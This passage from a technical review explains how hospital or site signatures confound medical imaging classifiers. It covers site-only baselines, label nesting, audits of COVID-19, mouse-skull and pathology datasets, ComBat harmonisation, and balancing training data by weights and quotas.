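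*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction to rank every recorded attribute of a dataset, adjusting the result for chance and for the number of categories. The paper calls the adjusted result *utility* and pairs it with a measure of how well a network can read the attribute from the images. In a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs, the attributes with the highest utility for predicting malignancy were the year of collection (0.052), the image height (0.050) and the image width (0.048). Age was next at 0.035, and sex had almost no utility. Image size can indicate which camera or clinic produced a photograph, but it is not a property of the lesion.

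These utilities look small on a scale where 1 means that the attribute determines the label. To find out how much such attributes could affect a classifier, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, set its utility to chosen values, and trained classifiers. They then tested the classifiers on images where the mark always contradicted the label. When the mark's utility matched that of year or image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its original relationship with the label. This test was a deliberate worst case, but it shows that an attribute can be dangerous even if it removes only a few per cent of the uncertainty about the label.

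The adjustment for chance matters most when the groups are small. A group with a single film always has zero entropy, so dividing a collection finely enough will appear to remove all uncertainty, even if the divisions are random.

### The site-only baseline

Many papers compare a classifier with guessing. In pooled data, the better comparison is with the site-only baseline. The procedure has three steps:

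1. Calculate each site's prevalence in the training set.
2. Give every test image its site's training prevalence as a score.
3. Evaluate those scores on the same test images, and with the same measure, as the network's scores.

If there are several recorded fields, such as scanner, view and year, a logistic regression on those fields can supply the scores.

Suppose a network classifies 76% of the films from North and South correctly. That is only one percentage point better than the site-only rule, which would be right 75% of the time. Calling every film negative would be right 65% of the time.

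Patient characteristics should be tested in a separate baseline. In CMMD, age alone predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.68. Toufah and colleagues report this figure but do not count it as a fault in the data, because age really is associated with cancer among patients like these.

A model trained without images can outperform one trained on them. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 23,602 hip radiographs, 3% of which showed a fracture. The image network had an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. Some of that 0.89 probably reflects good clinical judgement, since a doctor who suspects a fracture has reason to mark the order as urgent.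 Even so, the image network's AUC dropped to 0.52 on a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on both personal and process variables.

The site-only baseline measures how much the site could contribute to a network's AUC, which may differ from how much it does contribute. If a network has a pooled AUC of 0.85 and the site alone gives 0.775, the difference of 0.075 does not measure the contribution of the lungs, because a network that used only the lungs would also correctly rank many of the pairs that the site alone ranks correctly. A network can also beat the baseline and still rely on the site.

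Toufah and colleagues at the company Qanary use baselines of this kind to decide whether training can go ahead. If image dimensions, simple measures of texture, or the sub-collection alone predict the label with an AUC of 0.60 or more, training stops until someone finds out why. They describe the threshold as a screening rule, not a statistical test. In CMMD, texture reached an AUC of 0.63, and investigating why led them to the split between D1 and D2.

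The researchers then kept only D1, where 51% of the breasts are malignant. D1 passed the checks on dimensions and texture, but a low baseline score rules out confounding only by the fields included in the baseline. When they later tried the serial number in the patient's identifier, it alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993, because the file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. A network cannot read the serial number from the pixels, but the images might carry traces of the order if it follows, for example, the date of the scan. The researchers did not test this.

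### When a site has only one label

The last step is to check that each site has both positive and negative images. *Label nesting* occurs when a label appears at only one or a few sites, so that site and label cannot be told apart.

Suppose North had sent only films with pneumonia and South only films without. A network that perfectly detects clouded lungs and one that perfectly detects North's metal letter would give the same answer for every film in the pool, including the held-back test films. The images, labels and site names therefore can't show which network has learned the disease. A training method uses only that information, which gives no basis for selecting the first network over the second.

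Under Bayes' rule, evidence from the lungs multiplies the prior odds of disease. Those odds are infinite at a hospital with a prevalence of 100% and zero at one with a prevalence of 0%, so once the network has identified the hospital, nothing in the lungs can change the ideal score.

The usual remedies fail when all the films from North are diseased and all those from South are healthy. Balancing requires healthy films from North to repeat or give extra weight, and there are none. A network that discarded everything associated with the site would also discard everything associated with the label. Correcting the scores afterwards would mean subtracting an infinite offset. Even measuring the problem is difficult, because a within-site AUC needs at least one diseased and one healthy film from the same site. Solving it requires new information, most simply healthy films from North and diseased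 films from South.

Having several sites for each label helps a little. If five hospitals send only positive films and five others send only negative ones, a marker used at just one hospital no longer separates the labels, but anything the first five share, such as portable machines, still does.

A few images of the missing label may not be enough either. D2 in CMMD contains both labels, but only 12 of its breasts are benign, so each one accounts for 8% of the pairs in a within-D2 AUC.

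Early COVID-19 research had this problem. In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee pointed out that many of these networks had learned from positive films from one source and negative films from another. They rebuilt a typical collection, with 408 positive films from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and other web sources. The negative films were the same 112,120 NIH films as in the pneumonia study, all taken before the disease existed. In this collection, the source fully determines the label, so a source-only baseline has an AUC of 1.

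A network trained on this collection did very well on held-out films, but its predictive performance fell by half on films from Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish films so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. They did this to check whether the gap came from different definitions of the disease, since published figures tend to show obvious cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

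DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish collection to be a better training set because all of its films came from one region. But a network trained on it also did well on internal test data and poorly on outside data. This is unsurprising given the audit's finding that all 1,596 positive films came from one repository, which covered several hospitals, and all 96,270 negative films came from another, which covered a single hospital in a different period. DeGrave and colleagues also noted that having a separate source for each label rules out a popular family of methods that train a network to ignore where its data came from.

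Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared this way of collecting films with a better one in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one network on COVIDx, the public collection associated with one of the early classifiers, and another on films from Henry Ford Health in the US, where the films of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same eight months.

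| Training collection | Internal AUC | AUC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The training sets were similar in size but differed in more than nesting, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. The comparison still shows how misleading the internal scores were, because the network with the perfect internal score did much worse than the other on outside films.

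### An audit of 23 pooled studies

In the most detailed audit of a nested collection, Schuler and Schuler examined 5,814 three-dimensional scans of adult mouse skulls, which the public database MusMorph had pooled from 23 studies. They trained a network to separate mutant mice from controls, using equal numbers of each. On 422 test scans, its accuracy was 0.872 and its AUC was 0.927.

A classifier that used only the name of the contributing study had an accuracy of 0.874.

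Four of the studies surveyed natural variation between strains and contributed only controls, which made up 78% of all the controls in the collection. Some studies contributed only mutants, and the rest contributed about four mutants for every control. Although the collection had equal numbers of mutants and controls overall, the labels were not balanced within studies.

The misaligned cases are the controls from studies that also contributed mutants. The network classified 36 of these 53 mice as mutants (68%), mostly with a stated probability above 0.99. It made the same mistake for only 7 of the 158 controls from the strain surveys (4.4%). The AUC was 0.729 among mice from studies with both labels and 0.992 among the rest. Even 0.729 may overstate the network's performance, because most of the mutant-control pairs used to calculate it still compare mice from different studies.

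The problem also affects classifiers other than neural networks. A conventional classifier based on 94 skull landmarks had an accuracy of 0.829 on the full test set but was close to chance on studies with both labels.

A second network predicted the mutated gene from 16 labels. Each label came from only one study, and knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label. The network's accuracy was 0.848, compared with 0.720 for a classifier that used only recorded details such as study, strain and sex. The network often confused closely related genes, but this is weak evidence that it had learned biology. Laboratories tend to study related genes together, so a network that recognised the study and strain would make the same mistakes. Of the second network's 20 errors, 18 were confusions between labels from the same study and strain, compared with about two expected if the errors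 were random.

To find out how much signal remained, the researchers built a matched cohort by keeping equal numbers of mutants and controls of each sex within each combination of study, strain and life stage. This left 924 mice from seven studies, and a classifier using only the matched variables now performed at chance. They retrained the mutant-or-control network on this cohort, and its AUC, averaged over the matched groups, was 0.77 to 0.79 depending on the random starting point. The best landmark classifier reached 0.72. In two of the three runs, the uncertainty interval for the network's advantage included zero.

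The skull scans contain some information that separates mutants from controls within a study, but its source is unclear. The laboratory used three scanners and the database does not record which one scanned each mouse, so part of the signal could come from the scanner. When the researchers held out whole studies, the network's average AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.65. That drop is also hard to interpret, because mutations in different genes can change the skull in different ways.

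Schuler and Schuler turned their audit into six checks. The first two can be run before training, and the other four need a trained model's predictions:

| Check | Result in the mouse data | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Count labels by source | Study removes 59% of the uncertainty about mutant or control | Whether the model uses the link, or whether scanner, study design or strain is behind it |
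| Fit a baseline without images | 0.874, against 0.872 for the network | How much of the network's accuracy comes from the source |
| Evaluate within each source | AUC of 0.59 to 0.85 in the three studies with more than five test controls | Whether the remaining signal is the mutation, other biological differences or the scanner |
| Measure how much probability the model gives to labels from the sample's own source | 98.8% for gene labels | Whether the model recognises the source, since a perfect gene classifier would do the same |
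| Compare the errors with the labels available at each source | 18 of 20 errors stay within study and strain | Whether those errors come from skull shape or from the source |
| Check that error patterns repeat in a second set of held-back data | Two apparent patterns reversed | Whether a pattern would hold in new studies, since both sets come from the same ones |

The researchers acknowledge that their collection is an extreme case and that they don't know how well the checks detect partial nesting. They also set no threshold for how much confounding is too much.

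These figures come from mice and should not be applied to patients. Laboratory strains are bred to differ genetically, so it may be easier to identify a mouse's study from its skull than a patient's hospital from a radiograph. The design problem also applies to hospital data because it depends on the table of labels and sources, regardless of what the images show. In that table, a laboratory that studies one mutation corresponds to a specialist hospital that contributes only cancers, and a strain survey corresponds to a screening centre that contributes only healthy scans. Schuler and Schuler recommend that curators publish the table with the data and that each source contribute similar numbers of cases and controls.

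## Measuring the site signature and trying to remove it from the images

An audit shows how much site information could improve a classifier's performance. Whether the classifier can achieve that improvement depends on how well the site can be identified from the images. Researchers usually measure this by training a separate classifier to predict the site.

### Training a classifier to name the site

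The set-up is the same as for diagnosis, except that the labels are sites. All of a patient's images must again go into the same part of the split. Otherwise, the classifier could predict the site by recognising the patient.

The sites should also contribute equal numbers of images, because otherwise a classifier can beat random guessing by always picking the most common site. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier identified the correct institution, out of 37, for 46.6% of chest films from the ReXGradient-160K collection. Random guessing would be right 2.7% of the time, but always picking the most common institution would be right 20.3% of the time. The scanner's manufacturer was easier to identify, with 85.7% accuracy across 15 makers, compared with 31.9% for always picking the most common one. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction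 for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing 7,000 images from each site, so that guessing between two sites is right half the time.

Both studies used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the internal features of an existing network. A probe measures how much site information the network has kept, while a classifier trained directly on the pixels measures how much the images contain. A low score from either is weak evidence that the signature is absent, because a stronger classifier might still find it.

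A classifier can also identify the hospital from disease. Suppose the films from North and South carried no site signature. A classifier could still name the hospital correctly for 75% of them by detecting pneumonia, since 60% of North's films show it and 90% of South's do not. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, for two groups, knowing only the label gives an AUC for predicting the group of 0.5 plus half the difference in prevalence, which is also 0.75 here. A higher AUC shows that the images reveal more about the site than the label does, but a lower AUC is inconclusive because the classifier may have missed the disease and found a weak site signature instead.

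Testing diseased and healthy images separately is therefore better, because the classifier then cannot use the disease label to identify the hospital. Even then, it may be using differences between the hospitals' patients, such as age or how advanced the disease is.

Repeating the test on crops helps locate the signature. If the classifier succeeds only on the corners of the film, lettering is the likely cause. If it also succeeds on a small piece of lung, the signature is in something like noise or sharpness, and covering the corners will not remove it. In their grid test, Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most individual regions of a film, and Compton and colleagues could still tell hospitals apart from crops of 8 by 8 pixels.

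Researchers should also train a new classifier and repeat the test after each preprocessing step. A classifier trained on the original films may fail on altered ones only because they look unfamiliar. The diagnostic network will train on the altered films, so it can learn any signature that remains in them.

### Four public chest film datasets

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a DenseNet-161 network to identify which of four public datasets a chest film came from. They used only films taken from back to front, so that the network could not infer the source from the view.

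| Dataset | Films | Films with no finding | Films assigned to the right dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 35,892 | 45% | 100.0% |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 14,180 | 23% | 89.7% |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 31,419 | 69% | 100.0% |
| PadChest (Spain) | 20,817 | 75% | 99.9% |

Overall, the network assigned 98.5% of films to the correct dataset. One published figure, a specificity of 0.973 for CheXpert, does not fit the others. It would mean that the network mistook about 1 in 37 of the other datasets' films for CheXpert's, yet it assigned nearly all of those films correctly.

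Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the signals are unrelated to disease, although they did not test the films separately by diagnosis. Their counts support most of that conclusion. Always guessing the dataset with the most films of a given diagnosis would be right about 43% of the time, so disease labels alone explain little of the 98.5% accuracy. Age may explain some of the rest, since 63% of the patients in PadChest are over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14.

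### From recognition to reliance in pathology

A high score on these tests shows that the site signature is available to a diagnostic classifier, not that the classifier uses it.

Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which gives their microscope images strong site signatures. Many groups build classifiers on features from *foundation models*, which are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 small pieces of tissue images, covering five cancer types and five sources. A probe trained on the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the source correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

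They then examined the mistakes of a simple classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features. For each mistake, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the site had no influence, a fifth of those neighbours would share the image's source. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is evidence that the classifier relied on the site, because similarity between images from the same source was producing wrong diagnoses. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier uses all the features as they are, and a trained classifier might give less weight to those that reflect the site.

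De Jong and colleagues also proposed a *robustness index*. It takes each image's 50 nearest neighbours and divides the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same source. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model.

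Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers rely on the centre a slide came from. For each of four cancer datasets, they kept slides from two centres and built training sets in which centre and diagnosis were unrelated, perfectly linked, or somewhere in between. In the test slides, centre and diagnosis were always unrelated. For most of the six foundation models they tried, accuracy fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, so the classifiers were using the centre.

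The strength of a model's centre encoding only roughly predicted how accurate its classifiers stayed when centre and diagnosis were correlated. KEEP had some of the weakest centre encoding and KAIKO had the strongest. Yet on one breast cancer dataset, with the same method of combining features, KEEP averaged 54.8% accuracy across the five levels of correlation and KAIKO averaged 61.6%. These averages also depend on how well each model detects cancer when centre and diagnosis are uncorrelated, so they do not isolate the effect of relying on the centre.

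### A screening classifier with borrowed cancers

Screening programmes find few cancers, so researchers may add positive images from other collections. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested this on 5,997 examinations from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, of which 149 were suspicious. They added positives from CMMD, whose images are digital, and CBIS-DDSM, whose images are scanned films. Every negative image came from Newfoundland.

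The researchers preprocessed all images the same way. They rescaled each image's brightness to run from 0 to 1, cropped it to the breast, blanked the background and flipped images of right breasts to face the same way as left ones. They then froze a network pretrained on mammograms, using the Mammo-CLIP weights, and trained only a small final layer.

To measure the signature, the researchers trained the network's final layer to predict which dataset each image came from. The classifier had an AUC of 0.9998 and was right for at least 98.8% of the images from each dataset. The three sources were therefore almost perfectly distinguishable after identical preprocessing, even from the features of a network that had never been trained to tell them apart.

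They then trained the final layer to detect suspicious images and tested it on the same held-out Newfoundland images each time:

| Training data | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Suspicious images detected at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 (0.686–0.785) | 66% |
| With positives from CMMD | 0.644 (0.582–0.703) | 55% |
| With positives from CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 (0.576–0.695) | 55% |
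| With positives from both | 0.620 (0.550–0.684) | 53% |

All three drops were statistically significant, although the tests treated the several views of each patient as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

A shortcut may have caused the drop in AUC. Every image from CMMD or CBIS-DDSM was positive, so the model could reduce its training error by recognising those datasets, without finding a lesion. But the test images all came from Newfoundland, and adding the same offset to all their scores would not change the AUC. A shortcut could therefore have caused the drop only indirectly, for instance if the final layer learned less about lesions because of it.

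Another result in the study is hard to reconcile with a strong shortcut. The researchers tested the classifiers on sets that included external positives but still had only Newfoundland negatives. A classifier that relied on which dataset an image came from would rank nearly all the external positives above the negatives. CMMD has about twelve times as many patients as Newfoundland has suspicious examinations, so if the test sets had a similar mix, such a classifier would have had a very high AUC. The measured AUCs were between 0.648 and 0.653.

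Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues mainly blame *domain shift*, meaning that the added images differ from the screening images in equipment, patients and type of case. The external positives were mostly clear, biopsy-confirmed abnormalities, whereas suspicious findings in screening are often subtle. A final layer trained on clear abnormalities may be worse at detecting subtle ones, even if it makes no use of the site signature.

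Domain shift can greatly reduce a model's performance by itself. Rafferty and Rajan trained a diagnostic DenseNet-161 on ChestX-ray14 alone, so it had no differences between datasets to exploit. Its average AUC fell from 0.921 on films from that dataset to 0.516 on films from CheXpert.

The sampling method could also explain the result. Each training batch of 80 images contained 20 positives. With Newfoundland data alone, all 20 came from the screening programme. Once CMMD was added, only about one in seven positives would have come from the programme if the sampler drew evenly from all the positive images. The classifier would then have seen far fewer examples of the findings it had to detect in the test. Adding normal images from the same external sources would help distinguish these explanations, but neither collection contains normal screening examinations.

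### Cropping and intensity normalisation

Cropping images to the lungs or breast removes lettering, metal markers and the shape of the border. This is worth doing because those features don't help with diagnosis, but it doesn't remove any site signature inside the organ.

Intensity normalisation puts the brightness of all images on a common scale. The mammography study used the simplest version, which subtracts an image's lowest value from every pixel and divides by the range. Suppose one scanner records three points in the breast as 0, 25 and 100, and another adds 10 to each value. Normalisation turns both sets into 0, 0.25 and 1, so the difference disappears. If the second scanner instead records the square roots, 0, 5 and 10, normalisation gives 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle value still differs between scanners. Rescaling also leaves differences in noise, sharpness and compression.

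Normalisation can even spread a site signature from a marker to the rest of the image. If a metal letter is the brightest object on North's films, it sets the top of the scale and makes the lungs darker than they would be without it. Cropping out the letter afterwards does not restore the lungs' brightness, so it would be safer to crop first. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues describe rescaling each image before removing labels and markers, so bright markers could have darkened the breast tissue in the same way.

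Removing the site signature can also remove signs of disease. Fluid in the lungs makes a chest film whiter, and a method that gives every film the same average brightness removes part of that change.

### ComBat

Statistical harmonisation estimates each site's effect on a measurement and subtracts it. The best-known method is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007 for gene-expression data. Researchers now apply it to measurements from scans and to the internal features of networks. For one feature of one image, the model is

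value = α + β × label + γₛ + δₛ × ε

Here α is the overall average, β is the effect of disease, and the label is 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. The site s shifts the feature by γₛ and multiplies the random variation ε by δₛ. Other characteristics, such as age, can have their own terms. ComBat estimates γₛ and δₛ for every feature. It then pulls each site's estimates towards their average across features, which stabilizes them when a site has few images. Finally, it subtracts the shift and divides out the scaling.

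The disease term is optional. Leaving it out causes trouble when prevalence differs between sites.

### How centring can create a site signature

Take a feature that disease raises by 10 and that the scanner does not affect. At both sites, healthy patients have a value of 0 and diseased patients have a value of 10. The sites are the same size, but prevalence is 80% at one and 20% at the other, so their averages are 8 and 2. The gap of 6 comes entirely from disease. A correction without the label treats it as a scanner effect and subtracts each site's average:

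| | Site with 80% prevalence | Site with 20% prevalence | Both sites pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Healthy | −8 | −2 | −3.2 |
| All patients | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each site, diseased and healthy patients still differ by 10, but in the pooled data the difference has shrunk from 10 to 6.4. The average for diseased patients is only 3.2 because four in five of them come from the site where the correction subtracted 8. The correction has also created a site signature, since patients with the same label now differ by 6 between the sites and did not differ before.

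The damage grows with the difference in prevalence. The shrunken difference is 10 times the average of p(1 − p) across the sites, divided by the same quantity for the pooled prevalence:

| Prevalence at two equal-sized sites | Difference between diseased and healthy, pooled | Difference between sites, same label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 34.2% and 1.2% (as at Mount Sinai and the NIH) | 8.1 | 3.3 |
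| 60% and 10% (as at North and South) | 7.3 | 5 |
| 80% and 20% | 6.4 | 6 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | no patients to compare |

In the last row, centring removes the disease completely.

A linear probe trained on all the patients, which is a common check, would miss this difference because both sites now have an average of 0. The difference appears only when the probe is run separately among diseased and healthy patients. This is unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove. If prevalence differs between sites and a correction makes the site averages equal, any linear score that still separates diseased from healthy patients on average must also differ between sites among patients with the same label. When disease has the same effect at both sites, the difference is that effect multiplied by the gap in prevalence, here 10 × 0.6 = 6.

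The researchers demonstrated the problem using chest drains in 19,237 films from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of films with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers applied LEACE, a method that changes a network's features as little as possible while giving the two groups the same average. Afterwards, drains were still detectable among films with the same diagnosis. The removal had appeared to work across all the films, because a classifier searching them for drains did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

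Centring also makes a patient's corrected value depend on the hospital's other patients. The same diseased scan has a corrected value of 2 at the first site and 8 at the second. A new hospital would need enough scans to estimate its average, and that average would again mix the scanner's effect with the prevalence of disease.

### Using the label in the correction

Including the disease term solves the problem in this example. ComBat then estimates the effect of disease by comparing patients within each site, which gives an effect of 10 for disease and, correctly, zero for the sites. This works only if sites have both labels. With label nesting, β and γₛ cannot be estimated separately.

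Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, describe two risks of removing batch effects from gene-expression data. A correction that ignores the groups being compared usually shrinks real differences between them, but one that preserves those differences can make the results of later analyses look more certain than they are.

When disease prevalence is 80% at one site and 20% at another, comparisons within sites contain only 64% of the information that the same number of patients would provide if site did not matter. An analyst who treats site-corrected values as ordinary measurements ignores this loss and calculates a standard error that is only 0.8 times what it should be. If disease had no effect, a test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% would have a rate of about 12% in a large sample, or about 39% if the prevalences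 were 95% and 5%. One way to avoid this is to include site in the final analysis instead of correcting the data beforehand. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls this a one-step method.

For a classifier, the greater danger is that the correction adds information about the label to the image's features. Suppose α and γₛ are 0, disease adds 10 to a feature, and a site doubles the random variation. ComBat subtracts the expected value for the patient's label, halves what is left, and adds the expected value back. The same scan with a value of 5 becomes 7.5 if its label is "diseased" and 2.5 if its label is "healthy", a difference that comes entirely from the label. If a team corrects its test images this way, the classifier's score will be too high. The method also cannot be applied to a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

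The solution is to estimate the site's effect using only training data and a model that includes the label, then subtract only the part of that effect that does not depend on the label. *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for maps of how strongly activity in different brain regions is correlated.

Wang and colleagues also compare two corrections for age, sex and head movement, one that estimates each effect across all sites together and one that estimates it separately at each site. Suppose a connection weakens by 2 units per decade of age at one site and by 6 at another, and the pooled correction assumes 4 at both. If patients at the second site are on average ten years older than the healthy volunteers there, the correction leaves a difference of 2 units that looks like an effect of disease. They prove that this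 error appears whenever the effect of age at a site differs from the pooled estimate and the two groups there differ in age. Correcting each site separately removes the error if the estimates are exact and the relationship is linear, but small sites give noisy estimates.

Wang and colleagues' full system predicted autism at sites left out of training with an average AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.638 for the best competing method, though results varied widely between sites. Performance dropped when they replaced the site-wise correction with a pooled one. The sites had similar shares of autistic participants, between 39% and 56%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the system would perform with the much larger prevalence gaps in some pooled collections. Estimating a separate correction for a new site requires labelled scans from it, so the team uses a weighted average of the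 training sites' corrections and acknowledges that the new site keeps its own offset.

### Harmonisation in practice

Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to the features of their six pathology models. For each of 48 combinations of model, dataset and method of combining features, they averaged accuracy over the five levels of correlation between centre and diagnosis, with and without ComBat. ComBat lowered the average in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. It raised accuracy in 9 of 12 combinations on one breast cancer dataset but lowered it in 11 of 12 on another, in one case by 8.5 points.

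The centring problem could explain some of these losses, since it grows with the correlation. The comparison cannot confirm this, because Carretero and colleagues report ComBat's effect only as an average over all levels of correlation.

Other results in pathology are more favourable. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting for the centre after pretraining considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising their work, reports that performance still dropped between centres even when they both standardised the stain colours in the images and corrected the features.

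## Balancing prevalence across hospitals, and when to leave one out

A network can usually still identify the hospital after images are cropped, rescaled and harmonised. Balancing changes the mix of training data rather than the images themselves. Once every hospital has the same share of positive images, shifting predictions up or down by hospital no longer lowers the loss in standard training, at least if the disease looks the same everywhere.

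### Undersampling, oversampling, quotas and weights

The pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks of each method. Mount Sinai contributed 42,396 films, of which 14,515 were positive, and the NIH contributed 112,120, of which only 1,353 were positive.

*Undersampling* discards images of one label at one site until the prevalences match. To raise the NIH's prevalence to Mount Sinai's 34.2%, a researcher would keep all 1,353 positive NIH films and a random 2,599 of the 110,767 negative ones. That leaves about 3,950 films, or 3.5% of the NIH's total. Lowering Mount Sinai's prevalence to 1.2% would keep far more films, but it would discard all but 341 of Mount Sinai's positive ones, which are much harder to replace than negative ones.

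*Oversampling* repeats images. Each positive NIH film would have to appear about 43 times to raise the NIH's prevalence to 34.2%. Random rotations and crops can vary the copies slightly, but they still show the same patients.

*Batch quotas* fix how many images of each site and label go into each small batch that the network learns from. For example, a batch of 32 could contain eight positive and eight negative films from each of two hospitals. At these quotas, after the network has processed 154,516 films, the number in the pool, each positive NIH film has been used about 29 times on average and each negative one 0.35 times. The quotas don't have to be equal, as long as the ratio of positive to negative films is the same at each site.

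*Weighting* keeps every film once and multiplies its contribution to the training error by

weight = p(label) ÷ p(label given site)

For each film, p(label) is the share of the whole pool with the same label, and p(label given site) is the share at the film's own hospital. The share of the pool with a particular site and label is p(site) × p(label given site). Multiplying this by the weight, p(label) / p(label given site), gives p(site) × p(label), so site and label are independent in the weighted pool.

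Positive films make up 10.3% of the pool, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's. To give each hospital the pool's prevalence, we count each positive film 0.30 times if it comes from Mount Sinai and 8.5 times if it comes from the NIH. We count each negative film 1.36 times if it comes from Mount Sinai and 0.91 times if it comes from the NIH.

| Method | Mount Sinai positive | Mount Sinai negative | NIH positive | NIH negative | Prevalence at each site |
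|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool as is | 14,515 | 27,881 | 1,353 | 110,767 | 34.2% and 1.2% |
| Undersample NIH negatives | 14,515 | 27,881 | 1,353 | 2,599 | 34.2% |
| Undersample Mount Sinai positives | 341 | 27,881 | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |
| Oversample NIH positives | 14,515 | 27,881 | 57,666 | 110,767 | 34.2% |
| Equal batch quotas (154,516 draws) | 38,629 | 38,629 | 38,629 | 38,629 | 50% |
| Weights (weighted counts) | 4,354 | 38,042 | 11,514 | 100,606 | 10.3% |

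The balanced prevalence can be anywhere from 1.2% to 50%. The network's probabilities will reflect that prevalence, so they need adjusting before a hospital uses them.

Weighting keeps every film but reduces precision. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 15,868 positive films are equivalent to only about 2,500 equally weighted ones, because the 1,353 from the NIH carry nearly three quarters of the weight. Weighting also makes training less steady, a problem that quotas avoid. About three in four random batches of 32 films contain no positive NIH film, and when one does appear it counts 8.5 times.

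Undersampling the NIH's negative films keeps all 15,868 positive films at full weight, but cuts the NIH's share of the training set from 73% to 9%. The remaining films are mostly from Mount Sinai, so the dataset loses much of the variety that pooling was meant to provide.

Small groups also raise the risk that a network learns a coincidence. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) consider a feature unrelated to the disease and present in half of all images. The probability that it takes the same value in all n positive images is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 512 for ten images. If a network could use thousands of such features, several would seem to mark the disease. Comparison with negative images rules out most of these coincidences, so discarding negatives makes them harder to detect.

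### Equal numbers from each site are not enough

Drawing the same number of films from each hospital equalizes the hospitals' share of the data but not their prevalence of pneumonia. In a batch with 50 films from each, about 17 of Mount Sinai's would be positive and, on average, 0.6 of the NIH's. The odds of pneumonia would still differ by a factor of 43, and so would the best site offset.

Balancing only the labels fails as well. If half of each batch is positive, regardless of site, the prevalence is 82% among Mount Sinai's films and 10% among the NIH's, and the odds ratio is still 43. Drawing more films from one site doesn't change the odds at that site, and drawing more positive films multiplies the odds at both sites by the same factor. The odds ratio changes only if the sampling rate of positive films relative to negative ones differs between sites.

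Hackstein and Bender found a related failure on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. They built training sets in which the same hospital cue accompanied 90% of the 100 positive images but 10% of the negative ones, and they balanced the labels in each batch. When the training set had as many negatives as positives, the classifier still relied partly on colour saturation, which varied with the hospital. Adding negatives at first improved the average accuracy across the four combinations of label and hospital, but accuracy fell again at 30 negatives for every positive.

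Balancing prevalence across hospitals can also leave it uneven across wards. Undersampling North's imaginary intensive-care unit to match the outpatient clinic's prevalence of 24% would keep only 26 of the unit's 500 films.

### Why weights can fade during training

A large network trained for long enough can fit every label in its training set. At that point a weight has little left to do. Suppose m measures how far a film's score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large m, the film's contribution to the cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

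w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 8.5 is therefore equivalent to moving the film 2.1 units closer to the boundary. This matters when m is typically around 3. But once a network classifies every training film correctly, it can keep lowering its error by scaling up all its scores. When m reaches 50, a shift of 2.1 hardly matters.

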